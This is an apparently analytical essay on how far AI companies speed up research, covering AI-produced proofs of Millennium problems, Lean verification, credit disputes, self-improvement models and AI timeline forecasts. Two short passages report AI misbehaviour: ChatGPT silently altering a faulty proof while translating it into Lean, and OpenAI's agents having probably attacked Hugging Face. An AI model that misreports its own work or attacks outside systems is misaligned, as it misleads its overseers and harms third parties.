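Comparing places also can't show how much the whole country gained, because the wartime laboratories drew scientists from other regions and some of them stayed. Gross and Sampat therefore compared American and foreign patenting in the technologies the office had funded. The two diverged sharply after the war, which suggests a national gain, though several of America's industrial rivals were rebuilding bombed cities, which may have held back their patenting. American inventors also shifted permanently towards electronics and communications, and some of them would otherwise have worked in other fields.

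In a separate paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat argue that parts of the wartime approach remain useful in a crisis, but warn against generalising too far. The office had an unusually good starting point because Alexander Fleming had already discovered penicillin, physicists had already split the uranium atom, and the armed forces were waiting to use whatever worked. A company that adds researchers to a field without such a backlog of usable discoveries should probably expect less progress.

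## What changes when AI companies do the research themselves?

To expand its research in 1940, the United States had to take scientists from other places and other work. A company with a capable AI model can expand its research by running more copies of the model, if it has the computing power.

Using AI models as researchers avoids two of the usual problems with expanding a research effort. The burden of knowledge is smaller, because a company trains a model once and can then start thousands of copies in a day. The ten-thousandth copy is also as able as the first, whereas the ten-thousandth person recruited would probably be less able than the first.

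Copies of one model may approach problems in similar ways, though, so they could duplicate more of each other's work than people would. That would lower $\lambda$ in the idea production function. If a company suddenly runs ten times as many copies, it will make discoveries about 3.2 times as fast when $\lambda$ is 0.5, but only about 1.8 times as fast when $\lambda$ is 0.25.

Only a few of the richest companies can build a leading language model, because it takes a whole server farm, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* (2026). By contrast, Héloïse Stevance, a physicist at Oxford, used her laptop and 15,000 examples to train an AI system to detect supernovas.

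According to the same article, these companies sell software to accountants without opening accountancy firms, but do science themselves because it is probably the best way to improve their models. Developers train a model on tasks with answers they can check, and reward it for correct ones. An unsolved problem in mathematics is a very hard task of this kind, because a computer can check the proof. AI companies are therefore likely to do best in mathematics, and their results there may be a poor guide to biology or engineering, where checking an answer can take years.

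### 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

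OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that a blow-up can happen when a fluid is pushed by a smooth outside force, which Clay's rules allow. Work began a week earlier, when OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The model ran as many copies, called "agents", which could run code and exchange messages within a group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others the opposite.

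Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. The researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then collected the most useful ideas and shared them among the groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents had started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

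People still chose the problems, moved staff and decided when teams should share their ideas. OpenAI's managers also avoided having every team bet on the same answer, since only one could be right.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from a single brilliant system. In one of their examples, a single influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of peptic ulcers, and most researchers dropped the idea, but a few dissenters kept working on it and turned out to be right. OpenAI's method only partly provides this kind of diversity. Its agents all ran on versions of one model, so any diversity came from their instructions and from chance. It is also unclear how much sharing ideas helped the agents, because OpenAI describes no comparable run without it.

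The amount of research effort the proof took depends on whether it is measured in time or money. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work, though this is probably too high because agents joined along the way. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If it was $5 million and a mathematician costs $200,000 a year, the project would count as 25 years of one researcher's work under the method Bloom and his co-authors used. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model, which the company can spread over everything else the model does.

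### A rumour and a method

OpenAI's agents were also finishing work that others had started. Most mathematicians in the field were using computer simulations to look for blow-ups. Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach in his 2021 doctoral thesis and developed it further with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes their method as an infinite cascade of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved flow, but together they produce a blow-up. The difficulty was that the outside force was smooth for each layer, but the combined force could be too rough for Clay's conditions.

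Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already trying to remove that roughness with AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. They succeeded for the Euler equations on 15 August. A computer confirmed the proof, but the AI models' explanation was barely readable, Scientific American reports, so the pair began rewriting it step by step. The rumour that reached OpenAI was about them, but it was wrong. They had not solved the full Navier–Stokes problem, though they believed they had a proof for an easier version.

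OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first with their Euler result. The dispute is over whether their work influenced OpenAI's later Navier–Stokes proof. Scientific American reports that the proof followed a method similar to theirs, and that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, emphatically denied any influence. The company said at first that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* (2026) reports that the company later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from the prompts Buckmaster had typed into Codex, its coding tool. Because the company investigated itself, outsiders have little evidence with which to check that conclusion.

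Even if none of the pair's ideas leaked, the rumour was valuable, because a company that believes somebody has just used AI to solve a problem has a good reason to spend millions of dollars on that problem that week. The software developer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI saw an opportunity to demonstrate its latest model. This was not a multiple discovery in the strict sense, because OpenAI might not have made its attempt in September if it had never heard of the other one.

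On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force, which would be a stronger result. Others can't fully check it until the pair release a file of numerical data. If the proof is correct, OpenAI was about eleven weeks ahead of two people, though they could read OpenAI's proof in the meantime and might have taken longer without it. Both efforts relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's description of the problem, calls the heroes of the story.

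### Four derivatives or five

The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to be in print for at least two years and gain general acceptance. Until then, confidence in the result rests largely on verification in Lean.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain why a successful check in Lean may not show that the written proof is correct. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true theorem, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least $-1$. The proof wrongly factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals $-1$ when $x$ is 0, while the original equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change.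 Lean therefore accepted a different proof from the one they had supplied.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one point, the paper controls the first $m$ derivatives of a solution using $m+4$ derivatives of the input, whereas the Lean version needs $m+5$, which makes its result weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions use different arguments and reach different bounds. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. They also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, but this worst-case result doesn't show how often translations fail in practice.

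According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch between the paper and the code hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether fluids can blow up, but it matters more for the accumulation of knowledge, because mathematicians who want to reuse the method will read the paper. If they borrow its four-derivative version, they can't rely on the computer's check of the five-derivative one.

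### 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made a publishable advance on roughly one in eleven. Counts of the release vary from more than 300 solved problems to 706 significant results, and counting manuscripts instead of groups makes the progress look about twice as large. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI promised to add more. Mathematicians will have to check the rest and decide which of them matter.

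These results needed much less organisation than the Navier–Stokes proof. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. An individual mathematician could afford that much computing, but only OpenAI had the model.

The October release is also a poor basis for projecting a trend. A new model given 4,000 old problems will solve the ones that have just come within its reach. The same model would presumably solve a much smaller share of the remaining 3,600 or so. To repeat October's success, OpenAI would need a better model or new problems.

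### Ten Balabans

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve its Millennium problem, mathematicians have to prove both that the theory exists, meaning that it can be constructed rigorously without simplifying assumptions, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of existence, but it shared the 1,147-page text only with a committee of five physicists.

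On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. Its members had checked that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and they published the code, but they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026). The committee has since released the proof too, after much criticism.

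Whether this solves half of the Millennium problem is in dispute. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit points out that Clay's official text excludes a weak kind of existence unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. He argues that OpenAI has proved only the weak kind. Edward Witten, who helped write that text, calls the proof a "very important milestone", which it could be even if it doesn't meet the conditions for the prize. Woit also rejects OpenAI's claim to have constructed a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), he objects that the construction lacks a Higgs field, an essential part of that model.

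The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, but it was very complicated. He believes ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s.

If Witten is right, a lack of skilled labour delayed the proof by some thirty years, and an AI company can now buy a substitute for that labour. This is the best argument that a larger research effort brings discoveries forward. But Witten expects the mass gap to take much longer, because nobody has left comparable work to build on. Navier–Stokes fits the same pattern, since someone had found an unusual method and taken it most of the way before a large effort completed it. The companies may be working through a backlog of unfinished research programmes, as the wartime research office did with penicillin. If so, their pace will slow unless humans or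 AIs keep starting new ones.

Secrecy also delayed other people's work. OpenAI says its models had produced the written proof by 9 September (quoted in Woit, *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, 2026), so the company and its committee had it to themselves for at least two months. Meanwhile, Alpöge and Ethan Sussman were working on the same problem and posting their drafts publicly. They said they also had an existence proof, in tens of thousands of unchecked pages. Within hours of OpenAI releasing its Lean code, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it, which they could have done in October if the code had been public then.

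### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how far the prime numbers stray from their expected spacing. It had been the most famous open problem in mathematics for 167 years. The next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified that the statement and the proof were correct. According to Anthropic, an earlier attempt by Claude had failed but produced a lesser result, which Alpöge and another of the company's mathematicians had examined.

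Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) recounts that he chose the approach, steering towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admits he doesn't yet fully understand the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but wrote that a proof and an understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

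Both matter for accumulation. Mathematicians have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof establishes all of them at once. But almost nobody doubted the hypothesis. Mathematicians mainly wanted the new ideas they expected a proof to contain, and they can't use those until someone extracts them from the code. Lean relieves one of Nielsen's worries about proofs too large for any single person, because anyone can rerun the check, but it doesn't help people understand the proof. Part of the burden of knowledge has moved from the people who find a proof to the people who have to read it.

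An individual may also have been close behind, or even ahead. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. Alpöge and Claude brought the proof forward by months at most if Masullo's draft is right, but the gain could be decades if it is wrong, since the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

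### Four years in Copenhagen

Credit is harder to settle in biology, where no program can check a discovery. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, which Amodei presented as a potential successor to CRISPR. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, as the New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

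If the group had done nine-tenths of the work, someone who knew only of the company's announcement would wrongly conclude that AI can do in days what takes biologists years, when it had shortened a four-year project by a few months. Judging what Claude added requires knowing what the group had already found and how much of it Claude used.

Buckmaster's complaint raised the same difficulty. Scientists who use a company's model often give it their unpublished work, so it can be hard to tell later where an idea came from. In the past, a company that wanted an inventor's unpublished ideas usually had to hire the inventor or buy the patent.

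### Research on AI itself

If AI systems can do much of the work of building better AI systems, progress might speed up even without contributions from mathematics or biology. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate.

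In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the direction. This claim, too, rests on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

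An AI can do a substantial share of a company's research without doubling its pace. Suppose Claude did 26% of the research with no human help, and the staff spent the time they saved on more research of the same kind. They would get through $1/(1-0.26)$, or about 1.35 times as much as before. To double their output, they would have to hand over half of the work. So it is unsurprising that Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace in the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

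This calculation treats all research tasks as equally useful. The gain is smaller than 1.35 if Claude mostly runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running, and it could be larger if Claude takes over the step that was delaying everyone else.

Independent evidence is scarce. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents running on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model did about as well on one of the questions. Two cases are very few, newer models might do better, and the original authors may have been hard to please because they were judging a rival version of their own work. Still, the result is what one would expect if these models are better at carrying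 out a project than at deciding what makes it worth doing, a judgement for which there is no automatic checker like Lean.

### More papers on fewer topics

Most scientists who use AI work outside these companies, and they gain from it too. In *Persuasion*, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth describes a 2026 *Nature* study of 41 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI tools published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%, and scientists engaged with each other's work 22% less.

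Requarth argues that AI tools need large amounts of data, so scientists who use them move towards subjects where data already exist. He compares this to searching under a lamppost because the light is better there. AI companies have a similar reason to favour problems whose answers a computer can check.

Some of the difference between the two groups of scientists probably has nothing to do with AI, since ambitious people may be quicker to adopt new tools. A 5% loss of range also sounds small next to a threefold rise in output. The loss is trivial if scientists dropped the least promising topics, but serious if they dropped neglected ones that would have led to a discovery like CRISPR.

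Faster tools also leave other delays in place. Requarth cites a former official of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, who says scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration. If AI doubled the speed of the remaining 55%, work that now takes 100 days would take $45 + 27.5 = 72.5$ days, so scientists would get only 1.38 times as much done. AI may also cut the paperwork, unless funders ask for longer applications once they are easier to write. Funders already ask for over a hundred pages, compared with four in the 1950s.

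### Who can use the best models?

The same tools can make small groups far more capable. Two people, Buckmaster and Alpöge, solved the Euler problem before OpenAI's agents had started. Edison needed a workshop full of mechanics to invent at his pace, but a mathematician may soon need only an AI subscription. The shift from individuals to companies could then partly reverse, with companies supplying the research effort and individuals deciding how to use it.

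What changes depends on how soon companies sell their best models. OpenAI used unreleased models for its proofs in September and October, so it could attempt problems with tools nobody else had. Woit reports in *Getting Access* (2026) that a small group of American theorists is arranging preferred access to models and computing power from the leading laboratories. This is secondhand, so the details may be wrong.

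He also says that a recent physics workshop held some of its panels for academics only. Many participants feared that if people connected to the AI companies heard their ideas, the companies would exploit those ideas with better models and more computing power. Their fear is understandable, but it would harm research if it spread. OpenAI could build on Balaban and Martínez-Zoroa because both had published methods that fell short of the final result. Mathematicians who expect a company to finish their work within days may keep such methods to themselves until they have the whole proof, which would prevent anyone, including the companies, from building on them.

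## How far does corporate research move projected dates?

To turn a larger research effort into an earlier date, a forecaster needs to know how much research a technology still requires. Say it becomes possible when knowledge reaches the level $A_T$, and knowledge today stands at $A_0$. Adding up the idea production function over time shows that the wait $T$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{A_T^{\beta}-A_0^{\beta}}{\beta} = \theta\int_0^T R^{\lambda}\,dt$$

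The left side is fixed, so the technology arrives when accumulated effort reaches a threshold. Raising each year's effort to the power $\lambda$ before adding it to the total allows for duplicated work.

Now let effort grow at a rate $g$, and let companies multiply it by $k$ today and keep it growing at the same rate. The new wait is

$$T' = \frac{1}{\lambda g}\ln\left(1+\frac{e^{\lambda g T}-1}{k^{\lambda}}\right)$$

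For a distant technology, $\lambda$ almost drops out and the date shift is simply

$$T - T' \approx \frac{\ln k}{g}$$

### Seventeen years or eight months

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If it grows by 4%, companies that double worldwide effort today would bring a distant technology forward by $\ln 2/0.04$, or about 17 years, which is how long effort would otherwise take to double.

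AI companies expand much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that their research effort triples every year, in line with estimates for their staff and chips. At that rate, doubling the effort brings a projected date forward by only $\ln 2/\ln 3 = 0.63$ years, or less than eight months, because the effort would have doubled in that time anyway.

The shortcut fails for technologies that are close. For one ten years away, it still gives a shift of 17 years, which would put the arrival date seven years in the past. The shortcut treats companies as if they jumped 17 years ahead, and so leaves out the research that would have been done in those years. This omission hardly matters for a technology a century away, because most of the research is done near the end when effort is growing. For one 30 years away, with 4% growth and a $\lambda$ of 1, the full formula gives a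 new wait of 19.3 years, a shift of 10.7 years.

| Original wait | Years saved by doubling effort, $\lambda = 1$ | Years saved, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 30 years | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| 100 years | 16.9 | 14.6 |

Duplicated work therefore matters most for the near dates that people usually argue about.

### Counting the same researchers twice

These shifts apply only to research effort above the trend. Suppose a forecaster extends a trend from a period when research effort grew 4% a year and expects a technology in 30 years. Growth of 4% a year roughly doubles effort in 17 years, so her forecast already includes that doubling. If she then reads that companies plan to double their research over the next 17 years, the correct adjustment is zero, not 10.7 years.

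If the companies planned to increase their effort by 80% over ten years, some adjustment to the projected date would be right. The trend implies an increase of about 49%, so effort would end up 21% above trend. This would bring the date forward by at most $\ln 1.21/0.04$, or just under five years.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and extend a trend whose inputs can't keep growing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their group's AI 2027 scenario, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Extending the 65% pace would put those events between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected progress to slow further, before counting AI's own contribution, because training compute and the number of human researchers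 would grow more slowly. Their group, the AI Futures Project, makes a similar assumption in its forecasting model. Counting AI's contribution separately avoids crediting AI with progress that came from buying more chips.

### A jump, a steeper slope and a ten-year test

If companies double research effort once and it keeps growing at 4% a year, a technology 30 years away arrives 10.7 years sooner. If they instead raise the growth rate to 6%, it arrives five years sooner. For a technology 100 years away, faster growth saves more time than the doubling, 27 years compared with 17.

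Slower growth in research effort can easily cancel the gain from a one-time budget increase. If an AI system is five years away with effort tripling every year, doubling the budget today would save less than eight months. But if effort triples for only two more years and then grows by 50% a year, the wait rises to 7.8 years.

Some steps take the same time however many people work on them. If the last ten of the 30 years are a safety trial, doubling the research effort shortens only the first 20, and the saving falls from 10.7 years to eight. A long test might also run alongside the research. If an engineer needs a 25-year record of how a material ages and starts the test today, the technology will take at least 25 years to finish, so even an unlimited research budget would save only five of the 30 years.

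### The genome race

The sequencing of the human genome is a rare case in which a company entered a research programme that had already published a finishing date. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to read the whole sequence of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter formed a company, soon named Celera, to do it within three years (Williams 2010, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*). By September the public project, which had finished only about 6% of the sequence, had a new plan to produce a rough draft by the end of 2001 and the finished sequence by 2003. Both sides published drafts in February 2001, and the public project completed its sequence in April 2003.

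Celera moved the Human Genome Project's projected finish forward by somewhere between nothing and two years. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* (1998) presented the new dates as a response to the company. But according to *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998), a press release from NHGRI, the American government's genome institute, the plan came out of a year and a half of consultation with hundreds of scientists, which began about a year before Celera existed. The planners could still have chosen a bolder date at the end of it in response to Celera, and Goodman's *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998) notes that they called their agenda "ambitious" and even "audacious". Celera probably had more influence on the decision to release a draft, since the public project had previously aimed for a near-perfect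 sequence.

The date-shift formula may explain why even intense competition saved so little time. The public project could sequence about 90 million bases (the letters of DNA) a year in 1998 and planned to reach at least 500 million a year by 2003, or growth of 41% a year. When capacity grows that fast, doubling it saves at most about two years.

The cost of sequencing changed far more than the finishing date. NHGRI estimates that the public draft cost about $300 million, and that a second genome of the same kind would have cost around $50 million in 2003. A draft of one person's genome cost about $14 million in 2006 and less than $1,500 by late 2015. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which reproduces NHGRI's data, starts at $95 million in 2001 and shows a sudden fall in 2008, when new sequencing methods arrived.

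Between 2001 and 2006, the cost of sequencing a genome halved roughly every 21 months. At that pace, it would have reached $1,500 around 2029. The comparison is rough because the estimates don't all cover the same work, but new methods apparently brought cheap sequencing forward by more than a decade. For a hospital that wants to sequence its patients' genomes, these methods mattered much more than the race to finish the first genome.

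Celera also slowed some research. It sold access to its data, and companies had to negotiate a licence before they could sell anything based on a gene that only Celera had sequenced. These restrictions covered 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, and lasted up to two years, until the public project sequenced the same genes. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of Celera's genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

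Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams also compared research on the same genes before and after the restrictions ended, and compared genes that Celera had held for different lengths of time. She consistently estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

She doesn't estimate whether Celera's entry was harmful overall, but we can do so roughly. If every gene is equally worth studying, a 25% loss on 6% of genes is a loss of 1.5% of all gene research. Over 20 years, that adds up to about four months of research. Celera would have made up for it by bringing the whole sequence forward by the same amount, which seems quite plausible. A lump-sum payment for its data might have provided the same speed without the loss.

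### Researchers that improve themselves

AI research may differ from genome sequencing, which didn't increase the number or ability of the people doing it. A better AI system can do more of the research that leads to the next one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines how far this could go without new chips, starting from the point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI research.

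In the simplest example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers contain enough progress to run twice as many AIs on the same chips. The first doubling therefore takes two months. If each doubling takes 50% more papers than the last, the second takes three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half. Each later doubling also takes 75% as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to eight months, after which the imaginary AIs have improved without limit. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.

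Eth and Davidson summarise this with $r$, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. In the idea production function, $r$ equals $\lambda/\beta$, or about 5 for chips and a third for the American economy.

For software that recognises images, they cite an estimate of 1.4, with a likely range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other software run from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. They raise their overall range to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out other improvements, such as better ways of adapting a model after its main training.

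Computing power grew throughout the period these estimates are based on, and researchers used it to run experiments, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from the extra computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grows but their computing power doesn't, they may spend much of their time waiting for results.

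Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, and that small experiments can often stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training a leading model can take months, but Eth and Davidson argue that efficiency gains can shorten this too. If efficiency rises 30-fold, a company can cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model.

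These replies show that a workaround is possible, but not that it would be fast enough. When the number of chips is fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their range for $r$ to between 0.5 and 2, which is very wide. If the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 13-fold in a year when $r$ is 0.5, but when $r$ is 2 it would reach whatever physical limits exist in about three and a half months.

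Some algorithms may also help only if computing power keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case, capability equals $\min(A,T)\times T$, where $A$ is algorithm quality and $T$ is training compute. With $T$ fixed at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further has no effect.

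### Nine per cent and fifteen per cent

The same 2026 paper, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, tries to measure whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmark results into one score. The condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon\times 6.5 > 1$$

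Here $g_A$ is the growth of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth of research effort. The economists assume both triple every year, so the ratio is 1. The term $\varepsilon$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index. The figure 6.5 means a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points.

The feedback is self-sustaining if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said a later Claude model made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, because $1.09^{16}$ is about 4. This is below 15%, and the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

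Even feedback below the threshold would bring projected dates forward. On these figures, one extra point leads to research that adds another 0.56 points, which leads to another 0.32, and so on, for a total approaching 2.3 points. In the long run, progress would be about 2.3 times as fast as the companies' staff and computing would produce without AI's help, though it wouldn't accelerate without limit.

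The conclusion is also sensitive to the inputs. In one estimate the economists list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would cut the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and if the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, it would be 19% a point. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

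The feedback could also start strongly and then fade. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only 49.5%. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison holds, anyone who extrapolates from the agents' early gains will overestimate the total.

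### What the forecasters assume

Newer evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research considerably. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7 times, which they had not expected so soon. These forecasters all now think that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. As recently as August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

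On Cunningham's figures, feedback below the threshold for self-sustaining progress would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast, so a doubled pace doesn't mean that the threshold has been crossed. But a doubling is more than many forecasters expected. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) an 8% chance, that a key measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029.

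The forecasts below are hard to compare because they concern different technologies and treat research effort differently. OpenAI's date, from *Research acceleration*, is a target, so it depends partly on what the company decides to spend. The forecasting site Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), collect dates from many people, who each have their own view of future budgets.

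| Source | What arrives | Date | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that replaces a company's AI researchers | Probably 2027 | Modelled, with no deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | The company's own plans |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Each forecaster's own view |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Each forecaster's own view |
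| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at almost all non-physical work | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Each forecaster's own view |

The institute's dates are medians that assume the technology arrives before 2100. Its experts gave that an 80% chance. Moving the dates earlier because AI companies are growing fast risks double counting, since the experts presumably knew about that growth. Adjusting for METR's November estimate is easier to defend, because it came after the experts answered in April and May.

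The AI Futures Project, which publishes its assumptions, moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At the time, the group relied mainly on METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added company revenue and a method they prefer, which tracks how much AI speeds up programmers. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the method estimates how often that gain doubles. A trend like this already includes the effect of the companies' growing budgets.

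The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rest too heavily on benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark over messier real work. He reports that between June and October, the length of real internal tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. This is good reason to distrust forecasts based on task length alone. It matters less for METR's November estimate, which concerns how fast a company's models improve, because AI can speed up research by completing many short tasks even if it cannot handle a long one.

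The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people who changed their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own pace. He adds that a pause or an agreement to slow down would delay all these dates.

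### Two weeks in August

Companies paused some research in 2026. In July OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

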